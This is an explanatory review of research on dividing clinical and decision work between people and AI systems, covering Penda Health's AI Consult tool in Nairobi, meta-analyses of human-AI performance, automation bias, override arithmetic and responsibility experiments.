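# Human-AI arrangements that work at small scale, and whether they can scale

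## What a working human-AI arrangement is, and three ways it can scale

A human-AI arrangement is a fixed division of work between people and an AI system. It sets out who proposes, who checks, who decides and who is responsible for errors. Researchers have studied such arrangements in clinics, citizen deliberation, fact-checking platforms and software teams. The cases of most interest are those where the AI helps with the task while people still understand and decide what happens. Many of these cases cover a single organisation or a short pilot, and it is not obvious that what works there will work at a larger scale.

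One example is AI Consult, a tool used in a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician types notes into a patient's electronic record, a language model reads the notes so far in the background each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. If the model finds nothing of concern, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician may leave unopened. A serious one, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, produces a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician then keeps the prescription or changes it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a safety net.

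### The parts of an arrangement

In the Nairobi clinics, the clinician proposes and the AI checks. In many other arrangements, the AI suggests a diagnosis or drafts a text, and a person checks it. If AI Consult misses a clinician's mistake, the patient gets the care the clinician would have given anyway, provided the clinician hasn't become careless because they expect a warning, whereas a person who misses an AI's mistake lets through an error that the AI introduced.

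The clinician also makes the decision, which normally brings responsibility for the result. The value of that decision depends on what the clinician sees and when. Penda Health, which operates the clinics, first considered running the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The developers also had to choose which problems trigger a red warning. They chose missing vital signs, but set a more lenient threshold for gaps in the patient's history because early versions flagged these too often, and clinicians may start to ignore a tool that constantly interrupts them.

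It is harder to see from outside how errors are discovered. A clinician can see and dismiss a mistaken red warning, but when the model misses a problem it shows a green tick, and nobody may learn of the error until the patient comes back or someone audits the record. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) adopts three properties from earlier work for judging how well a system handles errors. Detectability means that a person can recognise a wrong output. Correctability means that the person can fix it without disproportionate effort. Non-criticality means that a wrong output cannot by itself settle the diagnosis or trigger a consequential action.

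### Testing whether a person is informed and in control

Claims that a product keeps people "informed" and "in control" can be tested. An informed person can say why they made the decision. A person in control can override the AI (reject or change what it proposed), does so mostly when the AI is wrong, and could still do the task without it.

Asking a clinician for reasons is a weaker test than it seems, because the clinician can repeat the model's rationale without having judged it. Greengrass notes that a rationale's fluency is not evidence that it is correct. A stricter test would give the clinician a case where the model's rationale is plausible but wrong, and see how they respond.

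Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor can reliably reduce risk only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job. A stop button that does not work gives the supervisor only what they call a pseudo-option. Self-control can fail when someone watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours, nothing happens, and their mind wanders. The human-oversight clause of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) overlaps with these conditions. It requires makers of high-risk systems to let the people in charge understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

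A person can have all these powers and use them badly, and counting overrides will not show it. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is wrong in 10. One reviewer overrides exactly the 10 wrong recommendations, and another overrides 10 at random. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the second reviewer on average catches only one error and rejects nine good recommendations.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) surveys measures that distinguish these two reviewers. In most of the experiments it covers, the person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. One family of measures uses only the cases where either the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right and the other was wrong, because when the two agree from the start, researchers can't tell judgement from coincidence.

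| Person's first decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

These counts give two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they started right and the AI was wrong. Someone who accepts every AI answer scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, while someone in control scores high on both.

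Busy clinics can hardly ask clinicians for every decision twice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) instead had an expert panel review red warnings in their randomized trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The panel judged whether the advice was sound and, separately, whether the clinician's response was justified. Even these two judgments simplify what clinicians do. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or respond to a wrong one by ordering a test that helps the patient anyway.

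### Better than whom, and better at what

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards of success. Augmentation means people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means people with AI do better than either people or AI alone. If a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, the AI alone gets 85, and the doctor with the AI gets 80, the arrangement achieves augmentation but not synergy.

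If accuracy were all that mattered, that clinic should leave the doctor out. It may have legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep the doctor, and then augmentation is the relevant standard. An experiment can detect synergy only if it also tests the AI alone, and most do not. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated and regularly updated successor to the earlier review, could therefore base its synergy estimate on only a small subset of the experiments it collected.

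The other distinction is between process measures, which record how well people did the work, and outcome measures, which record what the work achieved. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert rating of the treatment plan is a process measure, and whether the treatment failed within 14 days is an outcome measure. In its *Types of Measures Overview*, CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, asks for a scientific basis for believing that a good process makes the desired outcome more likely. AI can weaken that link. Experts rate a treatment plan from the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the rating without changing what happens to the patient. Outcome measures avoid this problem but need many more patients, because bad outcomes are often rare and have many causes besides the clinician's decision.

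### How attention and skill fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It causes errors of omission, such as when a clinician misses a problem because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, such as when a clinician gives up a correct diagnosis because the software flagged it as wrong.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows from too many warnings or approval requests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms that could produce it. The first is cognitive overload, in which people lack the time or mental capacity to separate useful warnings from useless ones. The second is desensitization, in which people respond less and less to a warning because they have seen it before. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative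 warnings or less work, while the remedy for desensitization is to retire old warnings or change how they look. Adding confirmation steps to counter automation bias may make alert fatigue worse.

Deskilling is a decline in what people can do unaided after they have worked with AI. Greengrass distinguishes it from never-skilling, in which a trainee who always had the AI fails to acquire the skill, and from mis-skilling, in which a person absorbs the AI's errors into their own reasoning. All three can stay hidden for a long time, since performance with the AI may hold steady or even rise while unaided ability falls. Detecting them requires testing people without the AI.

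### Three meanings of scale

An arrangement can grow in volume, with the same design handling more cases. AI can easily produce more output, but the people who review it have limited time. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each AI draft needs three hours and twenty minutes for 40 drafts, and more than 33 hours for 400. The organisation can hire more reviewers, check only a sample, or cut the time per draft. If it cuts the time to thirty seconds, a person still approves every draft, but the approval is no longer much of a check. In *Will It Scale?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List count rising supply costs of this kind among five reasons why the benefits of a pilot shrink on expansion. Another is harm to people outside the programme that a small trial cannot detect. For example, a software team that doubles its output with AI may use up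 reviewers' time that other teams relied on.

An arrangement can also scale by moving to new places and users. Penda wrote its own protocols and a summary of clinical guidelines into AI Consult's instructions, and most of the users are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. Specialists in a large hospital would make different mistakes and would probably dismiss different warnings. Unrepresentative people and situations are two more of the causes that Al-Ubaydli and List name (the remaining one is a statistical fluke in the original trial). They advise including typical people and situations in the first test. When List and colleagues set up an experimental preschool in Chicago, they hired the range of teachers who would typically work in such a district, reasoning that thousands of schools could not all recruit exceptional ones. The AI's role can also change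 with the setting, and Sivaraman and colleagues warn that findings about an AI assistant may not hold for an AI that acts as an expert colleague or an alert system.

The AI itself can gain autonomy or capability, which are separate. Autonomy is how much an AI system does before a person checks it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a human instruction for each one. The paper treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple program has a lot if it runs calculations unattended. As the user's role moves from operator towards observer, the user sees less of how the work was done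 and has fewer chances to catch an error before it takes effect.

A more capable AI can cause problems even when its level of autonomy stays the same. Its errors become rarer, so reviewers get less practice at finding them and have less reason to look. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) build a mathematical model in which people who overrate the AI cut their own effort so much that joint performance can fall as the AI improves.

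Each kind of growth strains a different part of the arrangement, so success with one is weak evidence about the others. Penda could serve ten times as many patients in Nairobi, with clinicians hired in proportion, and still not know whether surgeons elsewhere would act on the warnings, or whether the model could safely change prescriptions by itself. Similarly, a coding agent that works for hours without supervision in a project with thorough automated tests may do damage in a project with few.

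### What each kind of study can show

Laboratory experiments show cause and effect most clearly, because researchers know the right answers, assign people to conditions at random, and can measure how the person and the AI each perform alone. But they are less realistic. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI. A session of an hour or so also cannot show alert fatigue or deskilling that builds up over months.

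Randomized trials in working organisations still test cause and effect, and the stakes are real. Researchers have to choose carefully who or what to randomize. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who alternated between working with the AI and without it could not realistically keep the two apart. Such a trial tests one version of a tool in one set of places, and the underlying model may be out of date by the time the results are published.

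Cohort studies follow groups over time, so they suit slow changes such as loss of skill, but other things change during that time too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts the objection that, in a well-known colonoscopy study, the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds.

Platform data, code repositories and usage logs record real behaviour in large quantities and are the best source on growth in volume, but they contain little about people's reasons. The record of a click on "approve" is the same whether or not the person read anything. People also choose when to use the AI, so comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of the tool with differences between the people. Theory can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in any actual workplace.

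These designs are all open to selection bias. Journals may prefer positive findings, and Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers choose which tasks and set-ups to study, so those in the literature may not resemble the ones used in practice. Their 2026 analysis leaves out unpublished work and papers in languages other than English, and it shows some signs that small studies report larger gains. Al-Ubaydli and List describe cruder ways to get a good result, such as repeating a trial until it succeeds or picking the participants most likely to benefit. A clinic that drops a tool after a month also has little reason to write a paper about it, while those who do write often have a stake in the product. Staff of Penda, which runs the clinics, and of OpenAI, which makes the model, co-wrote the 2025 AI Consult study. The share of published arrangements that work is therefore a poor guide to whether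 the next pilot will work.

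## Laboratory experiments on people deciding with AI advice

In a typical experiment on AI advice, a volunteer looks at a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, sees the AI's answer and then gives their own. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people with AI, people without it, and AI alone. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, so the analysis includes 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

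The review measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower (0.07 to 0.39) than the better of human or AI alone. On average, the pairs achieved augmentation but not synergy. A little of that shortfall may come from picking the better score after the fact, since the higher of two close scores may be higher partly by chance.

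Results varied widely around these averages, partly because of the type of task. The pairs did worse than the better party by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people and AI naturally divide creative work between them. A person supplies the idea for a document and the AI fills in the routine passages, whereas in most decision experiments both do the whole task and the person then has to choose between two complete answers.

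Relative strength mattered more. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One team's experiments show the contrast neatly, because they used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
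| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at the task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The review offers this as a hypothesis, and the meta-analysis doesn't test it directly.

### What later reviews found

The 2024 review covers experiments up to June 2023, which mostly used older, non-generative AI. The loss showed signs of shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23.

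The shrinkage did not persist in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first review. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, which supplied 171 effect sizes, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30. Errors in this process could shift the averages somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why the same pattern appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies.

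Medical reviews reach similar conclusions from less evidence. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies comparing clinicians with and without a language model. Only two could be pooled for a diagnosis and management score, which was 4.9 percentage points higher with the model. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is almost no help in predicting the effect at another clinic. Clinicians wrote better documentation with the model, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

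*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies reliability analysis, which engineers use to estimate how often a system with several parts fails, to data from 52 clinical studies. AI helped clinicians, juniors more than seniors, but a clinician and AI together rarely did better than the better of the two alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies of cancer imaging. Clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without, and correctly cleared 87% of cancer-free cases with AI and 82% without, although the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

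Few of these studies tracked patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually judged effectiveness by short-term task scores. The next section covers trials in live care, which give better evidence on patient outcomes.

### When overriding the AI pays off

Simple arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI alone is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its right answers by replacing them with wrong ones. The pair is then right with probability

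*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The first term counts the AI's right answers that survive, and the second counts the errors that the person repairs. The pair beats the AI alone if the total exceeds *a*, which happens when repairs outnumber spoiled answers:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *aw*, or equivalently *r*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. The last two columns of the table below show the results for 1,000 cases if the person changes 2% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

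| AI accuracy (*a*) | *r*/*w* must exceed | Right answers spoiled | AI errors available to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 2.7 | About 15 | 270 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 99 | About 20 | 10 |

If the AI is right in 73% of 1,000 cases, this person improves on its accuracy by correcting at least 15 of its 270 errors. If it is right in 90%, they must correct at least 19 of its 100 errors. If it is right in 99%, they change about twenty right answers to wrong ones and can correct at most ten errors, so the pair does worse than the AI alone even if the person catches every error. To break even at that level, someone who catches every error can spoil only about 1% of the right answers.

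The AI was 73% accurate on both the hotel and bird tasks, so the threshold was 2.7 for both. Final accuracy was 69% on hotel reviews, which implies that *r*/*w* was at most about 2.4, and 90% on birds, which implies that it was at least 7.3.

On a yes-or-no task, a person who ignores the AI and is right with probability *h* corrects a share *h* of the AI's errors and spoils a share 1 − *h* of its right answers, provided their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Their ratio is therefore *h*/(1 − *h*). Someone who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, which is enough to improve on an AI with 73% accuracy but not one with 90%. To improve on the stronger AI, they must also be able to tell which disagreements they are probably right about.

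The inequality treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine or law they aren't. If an uncorrected AI error does twenty times as much harm as a correct AI answer that a person changes to a wrong one, the threshold at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to about 5. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue for keeping people involved when they can prevent rare errors with severe consequences, even if average accuracy drops.

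### How people choose what to override

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in enough detail to estimate both shares. The decisions covered subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, which puts the threshold at about 3.3. In 21% of all cases the AI contradicted a person and was right, and the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% it contradicted a person and was wrong, and the person kept their correct answer 80% of the time.

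If people kept their answers whenever the AI agreed with them, they corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and replaced about 18% of its right answers with wrong ones, a ratio of 2.5. The person and AI together would then be right about 73.5% of the time, compared with 77% for the AI alone. Automation bias can't be the main cause of this loss, because people lost accuracy mostly by sticking to their own wrong answers.

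Berger and colleagues propose an alternative that requires less of people. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues used the unaided judgments already in the ten datasets to calculate how this procedure would have performed. It did better than giving people AI advice in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was correct, the tiebreaker agreed with it 71% of the time, twice the rate at which advised people switched to the AI's correct answer. But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the procedure is about as accurate as the AI alone.

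The arrangement also needs more staff, and its cost rises with volume, because between 22% and 49% of cases went to a second person, depending on the dataset. It also depends on people being competent at the task without AI help. On deceptive hotel reviews, which people judged only slightly more accurately than chance, some forms of AI advice with explanations did better.

A cheaper option is to involve people only where the AI is unsure, since the threshold is lower there. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025. The questions covered factual knowledge, long texts, hard science and spotting deception. The model got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model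 wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues' rule, which compared how confident each was, reached 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was of little use for identifying the questions where it needed help.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The model alone got 37.7% of these questions right, so *r*/*w* had to exceed only 0.6. People improved from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model, but the difference is too small to mean much on 122 test questions. They improved by 17 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it got wrong. People therefore gained mostly by adopting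 correct answers that the model could have supplied without them.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024. In their 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made participants more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. A persuasive explanation can make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, so *w* and *r* both fall, and average accuracy doesn't show which fell more.

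People may also misjudge how much new information the AI brings. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a doctor who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it already incorporates test results the doctor has. The doctor counts those results twice and becomes too sure of the shared conclusion.

Another approach is to give the person and the AI separate parts of the task, so that nobody has to choose between two complete answers. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts in advance, and the average gain over the better of the two alone (0.22) could have been chance. In 2026 they found that dividing the work was associated with better results against both standards, but this too is only a correlation. Xu and colleagues tested the approach directly by having GPT-5-mini split each low-confidence question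 into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on a fact-finding test, but did not rise on the three deception tests. The model had divided conversations by topic, which probably didn't help people tell whether a speaker was lying.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Radiologists distinguish three ways of reading images with AI, described in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. With AI as second reader, the radiologist reads the image unaided and then checks it against the AI's analysis. With AI as concurrent reader, the radiologist sees the analysis while reading. With AI as first reader, the radiologist examines only the places the AI has marked. The paper favours the second-reader method for important examinations, on the grounds that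 it reduces missed findings.

Across their 52 studies, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. But Berger and colleagues want to keep human judgment independent of the AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly compared consulting an AI before and after giving one's own answer, with 70 US doctors. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, such as medical databases and web searches, and then consulted the AI. Doctors graded the answers blind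 on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The second group averaged 75% on their first answers, which they gave without AI. With AI, they reached 82%, and the doctors who saw the AI first reached 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

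Doctors who consulted the AI second improved these actionable answers in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. Nearly all participants said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received the doctor's answer first, compared with 3% where it had not. The model had been instructed to disregard that answer but sometimes failed to. This makes its second opinion less independent than it appears, though developers could fix the problem by having the model commit to its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

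The inequality helps to explain why the reviews disagree. Seeing the AI's answer early makes people more likely to accept it, so they spoil fewer of its right answers (*w*) and correct fewer of its wrong ones (*r*). Suppose that going from doctor-first to AI-first lowers *w* by 5 percentage points and *r* by 20. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the lower *w* adds 4.5 points to the pair's accuracy and the lower *r* subtracts 2. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the lower *w* adds 3.5 points and the lower *r* subtracts 6. The better order depends on how good the AI is, so the result of a review that averages over strong and weak systems depends on its mix.

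The reviews also compare different things. Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked at arrangements where the clinician who judged first also made the final decision. Berger and colleagues found that people in this position stuck to wrong answers, and they propose handing disagreements to someone else. The two findings are compatible, because an independent first judgment is useful even though the person who made it is often a poor choice to settle the dispute. None of these comparisons measures whether doctors who always see the AI first lose the ability to work without it, a loss that could reverse the ranking over several years.

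### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested how doctors respond to AI errors. The experiment ran between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

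Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with some flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if performance on the other half was unaffected, the drop on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

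Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect is not specifically automation bias, and the design allows other explanations. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so doctors given flawed advice both saw errors and lost a strong AI's help on three cases. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error could still have scored lower than one who was shown the correct diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, unaided American doctors scored 75% on a rubric with similar parts. They were different doctors, probably with different cases, but their score suggests that 73.3% may not be far below what the Pakistani doctors would have scored alone.

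Wrong advice might also mislead people whatever its source. A mistaken note from a senior colleague can anchor a doctor on the wrong disease, which is not automation bias. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a third group that received no advice and a fourth that received the same errors attributed to a human expert.

If the drop comes mostly from losing the AI's help, the remedy is a more accurate AI. If it comes mostly from undue trust in machines, a more accurate AI could make things worse by giving doctors less reason to check. In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad recommendations, but there was no untrained group, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the drop.

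### Who answers for the result

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what doctors were told about responsibility. They recruited 105 licensed doctors through a Chinese online platform and analysed data from 96, with 24 in each of four groups. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases adapted from licensing-exam questions. For each case, they gave a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

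The control group read no special statement about responsibility. A second group had full responsibility for the diagnosis, and a third shared it equally with the AI's developers. The fourth group, whose arrangement Liu and Wu call dynamic, saw reminders about accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
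| No statement (control) | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, which counts against the view that holding doctors liable will make them check the AI properly. Doctors with equal responsibility were less accurate than the control group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and they were much worse at judging how likely they were to be right. The dynamic group did better than all the others.

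Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the control group. But accuracy differed by 22 points between the equal and dynamic groups, so the reminders seem to have affected which answers doctors changed more than how many. A higher *r*/*w* would produce this pattern, which a count of overrides would not show.

The size of the effect is reason for some caution. Language models have done well on medical licensing questions since GPT-4, so it is odd that a group that revised its answers more often after seeing GPT-5.2's advice ended up below the control group. With 24 doctors per group and ten cases each, a few unusual participants could move the averages a lot. Liu and Wu specified their analysis before collecting data but registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards. They did not measure how responsible the doctors felt,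 so they present diffusion of responsibility, in which each party relies on the other to be careful, as a plausible but unproven explanation. They also warn that the effect could fade over time because of alert fatigue, which ten cases are too few to show.

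## Randomized trials in clinics and breast screening

Two arrangements have been tested in large trials in live care, where patients' health was at stake, unlike in the preceding experiments. They use AI in opposite ways. AI Consult gives Nairobi clinicians who work alone a second check on every visit. In Swedish breast screening, an AI risk score determines which mammograms don't need the usual second check.

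### From a button to a background check

Penda Health had tried computerised advice before, building reminders for some common conditions into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, helped by other quality-improvement work at the time. But the reminders followed fixed rules that covered only a small part of what a clinician sees in a day.

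The first version of AI Consult, released in February 2024, used a language model to give feedback on any case, but only when the clinician pressed a button and chose a topic such as patient management. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and rated the feedback good or outstanding in 85 and harmful in none. Even so, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. An on-request tool can also miss errors, because a clinician who is wrong without knowing it has no reason to press the button.

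The January 2025 version therefore checks every visit automatically. Korom and colleagues describe the adjustments that its green, yellow and red signals needed. An early build had only red pop-ups, so the developers added the yellow bell to raise lesser problems without interrupting. They added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case a warning was coming. In testing, acknowledging a red warning triggered another check of a half-written section, which could produce a chain of pointless warnings, so engineers removed the trigger. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to be useful, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, partly because it was fast enough to give advice before clinicians made their decisions.

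### Fewer errors, after coaching

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study covers 39,849 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The model ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

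| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings were acting on few of them. In response, Penda had respected colleagues in each clinic coach the others, and managers told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The software also became faster and more reliable over the same period, so the study cannot separate the effect of these improvements from that of the coaching and feedback. The tool as first installed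 did little for diagnosis or treatment, and another clinic network that bought only the software might get only the results Penda saw in the first month.

Penda's chosen measure, the unresolved rate, also makes clinicians look worse when they correctly reject a bad warning, because it counts every warning they didn't satisfy, whether or not the warning was right.

The share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have been learning what to write in their notes to avoid warnings. By the end of the study, their typical note was about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Both kinds of learning would reduce warnings,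 but only learning to avoid mistakes would help patients when the system was down. Nobody tested the clinicians without the tool.

The doctors' ratings have a similar problem because they also come from the written record, so longer notes could favour the group with the tool. The raters also applied a demanding standard. The tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, or about one for every 14 visits, which implies that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without it. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. This disagreement makes a difference between the groups harder to detect but doesn't favour either one. OpenAI funded the study and selected the raters.

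Patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those given an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

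Penda's safety reports included two deaths, one in each group. The model had produced red warnings in both cases, but one clinician had no access to the tool. The other clinician had access, but the death occurred early in the rollout, when red warnings did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice caused harm.

### Better plans but no clear change for patients

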